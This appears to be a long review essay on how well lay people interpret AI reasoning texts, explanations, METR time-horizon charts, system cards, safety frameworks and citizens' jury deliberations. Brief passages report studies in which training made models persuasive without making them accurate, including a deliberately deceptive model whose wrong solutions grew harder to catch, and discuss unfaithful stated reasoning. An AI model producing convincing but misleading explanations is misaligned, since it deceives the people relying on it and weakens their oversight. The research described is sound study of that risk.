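*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote out their reasoning on 15 grade-school math problems. The researchers deleted one sentence that came before a target sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

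Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. They saw the reasoning up to the target and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A technical background, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy.

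Agreement among participants was not good evidence that they were right, either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Even if every member of a board agrees on how a model reached its conclusion, they may only have chosen the explanation that seems most natural.

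One of the problems concerned James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most people would pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model didn't need the earlier sentence about length because it could still find the length in the problem itself. Without the remark about breaking things down, it started on a different step.

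This example also shows why the result is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it looks. A sentence counts as having no influence if the model can replace it from elsewhere, but it can count as having a lot if deleting it merely changes the order of the work. In another problem the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the replacement began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", the same calculation done another way. The models solved every problem correctly, so participants may have understood well enough why the final answer was right, even though they couldn't work out what had produced each sentence.

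They were also right much more often about DeepSeek-R1 (37.8% of the time) than about Qwen3-32B (20.9%, which is worse than guessing). With Qwen3-32B, their ordinary sense of how the parts of a text connect seems to have misled them.

Du and colleagues measured something closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, which is how much each step affected the final answer. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

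importance = probability after the step − probability before it

In one geometry problem, the model generated two similar remarks about whether it had made an error. The first changed nothing, while the second led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped a lot when the answer was wrong and much less when it was right. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well a juror would do. But if the text contains only part of the information, even a careful reader can recover only that part. The question of which step mattered is then partly outside the text's scope, just as an importance chart can't show a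 rejected applicant what to change.

Sometimes no single reasoning step matters much. In 61% of responses from a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode on, the model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step to the last. Du and colleagues infer that it had effectively solved those problems before it started to write. This inference goes a little too far, because every continuation included new reasoning that the model may have needed. The result does suggest that the written argument was one of many that would have led to the same answer.

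### Predicting the model's other answers

A decision-maker may not need to know which sentence caused which if the explanation helps predict what the model will do. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

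Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

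The paper's figures give little support for its conclusion that explanations consistently help people predict the model. With 100 predictions for each of seven types of question, a gain of two percentage points could easily be chance. Confidence rose far more, although some of that rise may come from considering the questions a second time. For questions that changed an assumption in the original, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

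Volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a rule that also covers the new question, but not when the new question changes a condition the explanation didn't mention. Some explanations misled volunteers with an irrelevant detail. One volunteer reasoned that because the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would call police officers' work dangerous.

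Training a model to explain itself may not help others predict its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested trained explanations on other AI models, which tried to predict how the explained model would respond to altered prompts. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. People may react differently, but a bad explanation could hurt an expert who has a fair idea of how a system behaves more than a novice who would otherwise be guessing.

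### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

By 2024 researchers had evidence that training could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a standard method. People with a few minutes to check the answers then approved more of the wrong ones, even though the models had not improved at the tasks. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get math problems right made its solutions harder to follow. Also training it to write solutions that a smaller model could check made its correct solutions easier for people to verify. The same procedure also produced a model intended to deceive, and its wrong solutions became harder for people to catch as training continued.

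Later experiments tested whether the reasoning text itself persuades people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations.

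| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides and higher than the 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. The table therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning is "persuasive but not informative" and leads people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

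The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Arguments on both sides look best, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so gaps of four or seven percentage points are weak evidence. A board could reasonably ask an AI system to argue against its own answer while waiting for a larger study, since asking takes almost no effort.

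A separate model wrote the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered, so they could not describe how the AI had reached its answer. People still found 83% of them helpful for understanding this, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. If anything, people judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the reasoning unhelpful.

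The exam problems were too hard for most participants to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that a careful reader could find. They showed each of 800 people one example of an AI system reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

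| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps are harder for a reader to spot than contradictions, because the reader has to imagine what the missing step would have been rather than compare two sentences. They were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six AI systems. Anyone who shortens a model's reasoning for a board should therefore worry most about what gets cut.

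Confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. They did not change reported trust or agreement with the verdict, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error. They may have read less critically, or noticing an error may have turned people against the verdict.

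Flawed reasoning can still be faithful. A model can accurately report a bad argument that led it to its answer, and a careful reader may catch the flaw. Stated reasoning is unfaithful when it had nothing to do with the answer, even if the argument is excellent. Participants in Park and colleagues' study had a chance of catching the errors only because they appeared in the stated reasoning.

### Lay readers and internal features

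Interpretability findings might show when a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, but lay people would have to understand the findings, and there is very little evidence on whether they can. The closest thing to a test is the study of ELIA, in which 18 computer science undergraduates explored three kinds of internal analysis, including circuit diagrams, with explanations written by an AI model. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind. Those new to language models got 95% right, and the most experienced got everything right.

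Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations helped novices catch up, but it could equally mean that the questions were easy. With nearly everyone close to full marks, a test of 18 people could not reveal much of a gap between novices and experts. The scores alone also don't show how the students would have done without the explanations. And because the participants studied computer science, even the novices were not very representative of lay people.

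The explanations were mostly accurate. An automatic check confirmed between 87% and 100% of their factual statements, depending on the analysis, and at least 96% for the circuit diagrams. But this check only compared the text with the data behind the diagrams. To test whether the diagrams captured what the model was doing, Eidt and Feldhus disabled the features and paths shown in them. This changed the model's output much more than disabling random ones did.

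Novices may also rate explanations too generously. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) collected ratings for explanations of the internals of a neural network that was not a language model. On average, novices rated the explanations 4.29 out of 5 for correctness and 4.16 for trustworthiness, while experts rated them 3.63 and 3.55. Novices probably couldn't tell whether the explanations were correct, so their ratings probably reflect how convincing the explanations seemed, much as irrelevant sentences about the brain impress people without training.

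People may learn more if they can change a feature and watch what happens. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) let 19 people see and change a chatbot's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and social class while they talked to it. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he set his social class to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Participants did not need to understand the mathematics to see that the estimate affected the advice. However, most had a background in science or technology, and the researchers recorded their reactions without testing their understanding.

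*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a fairly simple test in which people see an explanation of part of a model, predict the model's behavior on new inputs, and are compared with people who saw no explanation. To test lay decision-makers, researchers should recruit company directors and people called for jury service, and should know in advance what drives the model's behavior.

Researchers could, for instance, train a model to label hospital complaints urgent or routine based on whether they mention a lawyer. All participants would see the same ten decisions, and one group would see nothing else. Two groups would also get the true explanation, that a feature for legal threats drives the "urgent" label, one as a circuit diagram and the other as a plain paragraph. Two more groups would get a false explanation, that the severity of the patient's symptoms drives the label, in the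 same two forms. Participants would then predict the model's decisions on 20 new complaints, including some that describe mild symptoms but mention a lawyer, and rate their confidence.

If plain language helps only by preventing misreading, the plain paragraph should improve participants' predictions when the account is true and worsen them when it is false. A few questions that can't be answered from the account would test whether people recognize its limits. Finally, each participant could request one extra run of the model on a complaint of their choice, changed in any way they liked. Those who asked to remove the lawyer from the complaint and change nothing else would have found the test that exposes the false account.

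## How readers interpret published AI evaluation results

An evaluation result is a record of what a model did rather than why, so it can't be unfaithful in the way an explanation can. Directors and regulators are also much more likely to see an evaluation result than a circuit diagram. But experiments on how lay people read these results seem to be very rare, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from authors who correct misreadings of their own work, from critics, and from interviews with people who use the results. The best-documented case involves a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

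### What the time horizon measures

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks, and uses their working time to measure a task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

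To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The fit uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty. One way to write such a curve is:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance.

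In December 2025 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The table shows what that would mean if b were 0.6, a value made up for this example.

| Time a human needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 42% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With these numbers, "the model can do five-hour tasks" would be wrong about both shorter and longer tasks, because the model would fail at one in five half-hour tasks and complete about one in five tasks that take a person a full working week.

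The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who reruns a failed task may therefore see it fail again.

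METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks and estimating the horizon again each time. In this case, 2.5% of the estimates fell below the interval and 2.5% above it. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A reader who remembers only "4 hours 49 minutes" has a figure that looks accurate to the minute but could easily be off by hours.

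The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models improved faster than the test did. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

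METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months.

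### How people misread the chart

Kwa published a list of corrections in January 2026, and the first was that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently. METR's own page addresses this misreading near the top of its list of questions. The mistake is easy to make because a "time horizon" given in hours sounds like a measure of how long a system can run. One teaching version of the chart, for example, presents the figures as predictions of how long agents can operate before they fail.

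A director who makes this mistake might read that a model has a five-hour horizon and require a person to check its work every five hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If this model works five times as fast, then before the first check it could attempt five tasks that would each take a person five hours, and it would probably fail at two or three of them. An agent can also run for days without doing anything difficult. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

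Readers also applied the result to other kinds of work. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected that social media posts applied it to tasks in general, although METR's paper did not. Kwa agrees that horizons differ enormously between fields. When METR applied its method to tasks that require viewing and using a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

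Even within software, the hours in a model's time horizon reflect how long tasks take people who are new to the project. METR's testers are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner. A company that multiplied a model's horizon by its engineers' hourly pay would therefore overestimate the savings.

These misreadings matter because the chart has reached people with power. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the science of AI risk. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists took the chart as a sign that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety took it as a sign of catastrophe. It also reports that chief executives changed their strategy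 in case AI replaced whole departments, and that MIT Technology Review had called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The chart does not measure how close human-level AI is, how likely a catastrophe is, or whether AI can replace a department.

METR's staff have publicly tried to correct misreadings of their results. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", as Thompson recounts. Kwa wanted readers to put less weight on any one model's horizon and more on the long-run trend. In February 2026, METR published a page that explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

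This may not have helped much. The headline of Faisal's November article kept one limit, that AI "still fails the judgment test", but left out the success rate and the kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that knows the subject well, loosely describes the score as the longest task a model can complete. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper put it at about seven. The faster figure probably comes from models released later.

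Somebody who only sees the number in a headline won't see a correction on METR's website. It would be safer to include the limits in the shortest version of the result: "Opus 4.5 should succeed at about half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled outsider about five hours." This is longer than "a five-hour time horizon", but the reader no longer has to guess what the five hours refer to. A researcher could test both versions by asking readers how long the model can run without supervision, to which the right answer is "cannot tell".

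### Criticism of the measure

Some disputes about the chart concern the measurement itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human testers are a very small, biased sample drawn from its peers. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and it found that agents do worse on messier work. METR describes its testers as professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa admits that the best engineers would be faster and that few tasks have more than a handful of human attempts.

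Kwa's main defense is that errors in the human times hardly affect the trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) later checked this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculating the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could multiply or divide them by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

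So METR can tell a legislator how fast AI is improving at software tasks with more confidence than it can say how capable a particular model is. But Kwa reports a colleague's warning that, for most of the longest tasks, METR has only estimated how long humans take. If METR consistently overestimated those times, the recent acceleration would look larger than it was.

The time-horizon scale can mislead readers even if every human completion time is accurate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours,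 although both are tenfold. A director who sees a straight line on the chart would naturally assume that the two rises represent equal progress.

Other critics doubt that the results carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models in September 2026, Naam's projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

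The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks, because METR did not measure those horizons. Naam projected them from a separate index of AI capability. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses, which would make a model's horizon seem shorter than it is. But other evidence points the same way as the comparison. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

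Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* also objects to the 50% success rate, because the same rate can be excellent or disastrous depending on how the output is used. A programmer who checks every result can keep the good ones and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers may need at least 95%. Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time.

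METR could in principle publish a 99% horizon, which is what a hospital would want to know. Kwa estimates that this would require about 300 very different tasks at every length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Readers therefore can't learn from the chart what a model can do almost every time, however well somebody explains it.

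### System cards and benchmark scores

AI companies publish most of their test results in system cards, long documents released with a new model. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for the model's system card, and the summary is a fair sample of what a director would have to read. It describes the model as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. A reader who misses that qualifier will think the claim covers all kinds of tasks.

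Readers also need to know how much weight to give the summary. METR made the observations in September, mostly through the same kind of access an outside programmer would have, and the card came out in November. By then METR had published a broader assessment using much more internal information, in which the same version of the model appears as "Model 3 Early". METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary's text before METR approved it. These disclosures are useful, but a director would have to notice them, find the broader assessment and work out that "Model 3 Early" was the same model.

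Benchmark scores can also leave out what was measured. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which sounds like a score on the whole of a well-known mathematics benchmark. They traced the figure to accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Evaluation Cards attach these details to every score, so a reader can click from a broad claim down to the single measurement behind it.

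The system also adds four kinds of warning to a score, covering whether others could repeat the test, how fully the test was documented, who reported the result, and whether different reports are comparable. Each record has a Research view and a Policy view, because a researcher may want the exact settings while an official wants to know whether the score supports a claim. Separate views could avoid the trouble committees had when they wrote one text for both jurors and appeal judges.

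Reuel and colleagues applied the system to more than 100,000 published results. In 98.2% of cases, only one party reported a given model's score on a given benchmark, so there was no other score to compare it with. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. In matched reports, outside testers provided 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat a test, and developers provided none.

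At least one of the details is missing for 96.5% of the results, so nearly every score would carry a warning that it can't be repeated. Policy readers could reasonably start to ignore such a common warning. Ranking the gaps by how much they could change the score might be more useful.

The team interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles from nine organizations for advice on the design. (The number of interviews is ten in the abstract and twelve in the main text.) They asked which details were essential and found that the answers depended on the reader's job. Ten interviewees, five of whom seem from their codes to have been in policy, raised or discussed the detail lost when a report reduces an evaluation to a model, a benchmark and a score.

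The interviews are good evidence of what policy readers want, but they did not test comprehension. Even very favorable interviews would not show that officials read a score more accurately with a card than without one. People who learned to interpret the credit charts correctly did not rate those charts as significantly easier to understand, so readers' opinions can overstate or understate how well they understand a document. A proper test would give some officials the card and others an ordinary leaderboard, then ask both groups which claims the scores support. Some of those claims should be ones that neither document can settle.

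### Whether more detail helps

Evaluation Cards give readers more information about each score. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, warn that more technical detail can make a result more ambiguous to a lay reader if it comes without context. Their example is an "11% hallucination rate". An executive given a second decimal place, or the name of the statistical method, still would not know what it is 11% of, which users it concerns, or under what conditions.

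This claim is based on two earlier works from research on communication between experts and lay people, not on an experiment with AI results. It fits the apartment-price experiment and the pooled study of jury instructions, in which extra material seemed to hinder people. But neither finding shows that a short report is always better. An interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes is also technical detail, and leaving it out makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

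Schwartz and Waters are asking for information that benchmarks don't provide. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials, which don't show a city planner how a virus will spread through one school system. Similarly, an executive can't learn from a mathematics score whether a tool will save staff time or create more work. Their project, FRAME, plans to have panels of people use AI systems on realistic tasks and describe what happened, then turn the reports into indicators for decision-makers. These indicators could provide the missing information, but FRAME would still need to test whether executives understand them better than benchmark scores. FRAME also sells sponsored trials, although it says sponsors have no influence over methods or publication.

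### Words for risk

Companies often describe risk in familiar words that are hard to apply, such as "low", "acceptable" or "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

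A director could restate such a policy perfectly and still not know when the company would stop. The vagueness may also matter in court, because a jury would struggle to decide whether a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

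Their own scores can also be misread. Anthropic came first with 34%, which a reader could take to mean that its models are 34% safe or that it manages a third of the risks. The score measures how many written commitments match a list of 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It doesn't measure whether a company follows its own policy, so the company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

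The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences that used these terms. People took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the word. So a table of definitions elsewhere in a report is probably not enough to convey the intended meanings.

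In its summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card, METR was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" could mean anything from almost no chance to one in three. A board might accept a risk near zero but refuse a one-in-three risk. It would help if METR printed the range it had in mind, if it had one. A precise figure with no basis would be worse than the word, and in that case METR could instead say what evidence would change its opinion.

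"Low risk" is even harder to interpret, because risk combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. The label could describe either a small chance of a disaster or a good chance of a minor nuisance. Readers also have to guess what the risk is being compared with. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to that of competitors, so a model could be called low risk because it adds little to a danger that is already large.

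### Rewriting a safety result

Parents, teachers and officials may soon see AI safety results on labels like those on food. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose such labels in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* because benchmark results rarely reach people outside the field in a usable form. But unlike a calorie, which is the same in every food, a safety score depends on the test. Their headline result is that models avoided harms in only 53.1% of evaluations. On a label, this would look as if chatbots harm their users almost half the time.

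The number means something much narrower. The researchers took descriptions of good and bad behavior from experts and existing benchmarks and turned them into 809 separate measures. Other AI models played teenagers and adults in conversations of six turns, following scenarios that deliberately challenged the chatbot. An AI judge then decided whether the chatbot had shown the behavior. No real teenager took part in the conversations. A version for a school board might read:

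Researchers tested ten AI chatbots in 48,540 short, deliberately challenging conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. On average, the chatbots avoided the harmful behavior being tested about 53 times in 100, and showed the helpful behavior being tested about 69 times in 100. An AI system judged the conversations. Human experts checked some of them, and their majority opinion matched the AI judge's in about 83 of every 100 cases. These results do not measure how often any of the chatbots behaves harmfully in ordinary use, or whether anyone came to harm.

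The rewrite is several times as long as the headline, mostly because it describes what the researchers counted. It gives the rates as whole numbers because decimal places would suggest more accuracy than the judging allows. If the experts were always right and the AI judge erred equally often in both directions, a true rate of 78% for helpful behavior would be measured as about 69%, while the rate for avoiding harm would barely change. The true gap between the two rates could therefore be wider than the measured one.

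The last sentence of the rewrite most needs testing, because people who had only a short note with a chart mostly failed to notice what the chart left out. A researcher could give a few dozen parents either the headline or the rewrite and ask three questions. Did the chatbots do better at being helpful or at avoiding harm? Who decided whether a reply was harmful? How often will the chatbot at their child's school say something harmful? Parents who read the rewrite should answer the first two correctly and reply "cannot tell" to the third. If many answer "about half the time", the rewrite needs another draft.

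## Citizens' juries, courts and regulators that act on explanations of AI

Citizens' juries are panels of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who study a policy question and recommend an answer. Unlike a parent who reads a safety label in a few minutes with nobody to ask, jurors have several days and can question experts. Juries are therefore a chance to see what lay people can do with technical material when they have time and good teachers.

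### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, commissioned the juries together with health researchers in Manchester. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied and the organizers chose 18 for each city. The jurors were broadly similar to the English population in age, gender and education, and each received £500.

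ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) lists the expert witnesses. Sonia Olhede described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster covered the law. Andre Freitas argued for putting accuracy first and Alan Winfield for putting explanations first. Jurors then chose between three imaginary systems in each of four settings. System A was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully. System B was right 85% of the time and showed which factors mattered, but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

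| Setting | A (75%, full explanation) | B (85%, partial) | C (95%, none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the hospital settings, jurors wanted a quick and correct decision and thought the explanation could come later, if at all. One group said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because jurors doubted that there was a single best person for a job. An explanation could also help a rejected applicant improve. Some jurors doubted that software could predict reoffending at all. They also wanted offenders to know what to work on and people to be able to detect bias.

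The hospital votes make sense given the systems' error rates. Out of 1,000 patients, system A would be wrong about 250 and system C about 50. For A to do as well as C, its explanations would have to help doctors catch 200 of its errors without leading them to overrule any correct decisions. The experiments with AI predictions give little reason to expect that.

But the organizers made up the numbers to make jurors choose between accuracy and explanation. Some experts consider this trade-off false, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge this objection, and also that jurors may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how such systems fail. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney but not from a rejected job applicant or an offender, which may explain some of the difference between hospitals and the other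 settings.

A single panel of 18 can also be unrepresentative. When asked about recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B after hearing the same evidence. The wording of the question also matters. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, without being asked to give up any accuracy for it.

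### Preferences without a test

The researchers recorded the jurors' discussions, votes and reasons, but did not test what the jurors had understood. The organizers' web page, the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a Coventry juror who now felt "like quite an expert". Courtroom jurors also feel that they understand their instructions, but they are often mistaken.

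At least one juror seems to have misunderstood the systems. In the criminal justice setting, a Manchester juror's stated reason was that system A's accuracy "is the same as a human, but quicker", although the researchers had defined A as less accurate than human experts. This is a single comment, but A beat B by only two votes in that setting. If two of A's supporters made the same mistake, correcting it could have put B first. A five-question test before the vote would have shown how common the mistake was.

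*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of survey experiments on the same trade-off, did include comprehension checks on the definitions of "explainable" and "accurate" and on how to use the slider for marking a preference. Such checks show that people understood the question, but not whether they would understand the explanations they say they want.

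Some of the UK jurors thought a patient or an offender might not understand an explanation, or might be in no state to receive one. The organizers didn't ask what an explanation should contain, how it should look or when to give it, so the juries' answers can help an organization decide whether to explain a decision, but not how.

The ICO and the Turing Institute also held discussions with people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. Data scientists warned against placating people with explanations that misrepresent the reason for a decision. Executives thought that some organizations blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost. Other participants feared that too much detail would increase distrust, expose trade secrets or help people game the system. All this informed the two bodies' guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which gives organizations practical advice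 but is not a statutory code. It has been under review since the UK changed its data law in June 2025.

### What European law requires

Several laws do set a goal for explanations, and they differ in who has to understand what.

| Law | Who has to understand | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | Someone subject to an automated decision | Understand and challenge it |
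| EU AI Act, Article 13 | An organization using a high-risk system | Interpret its output and use it properly |
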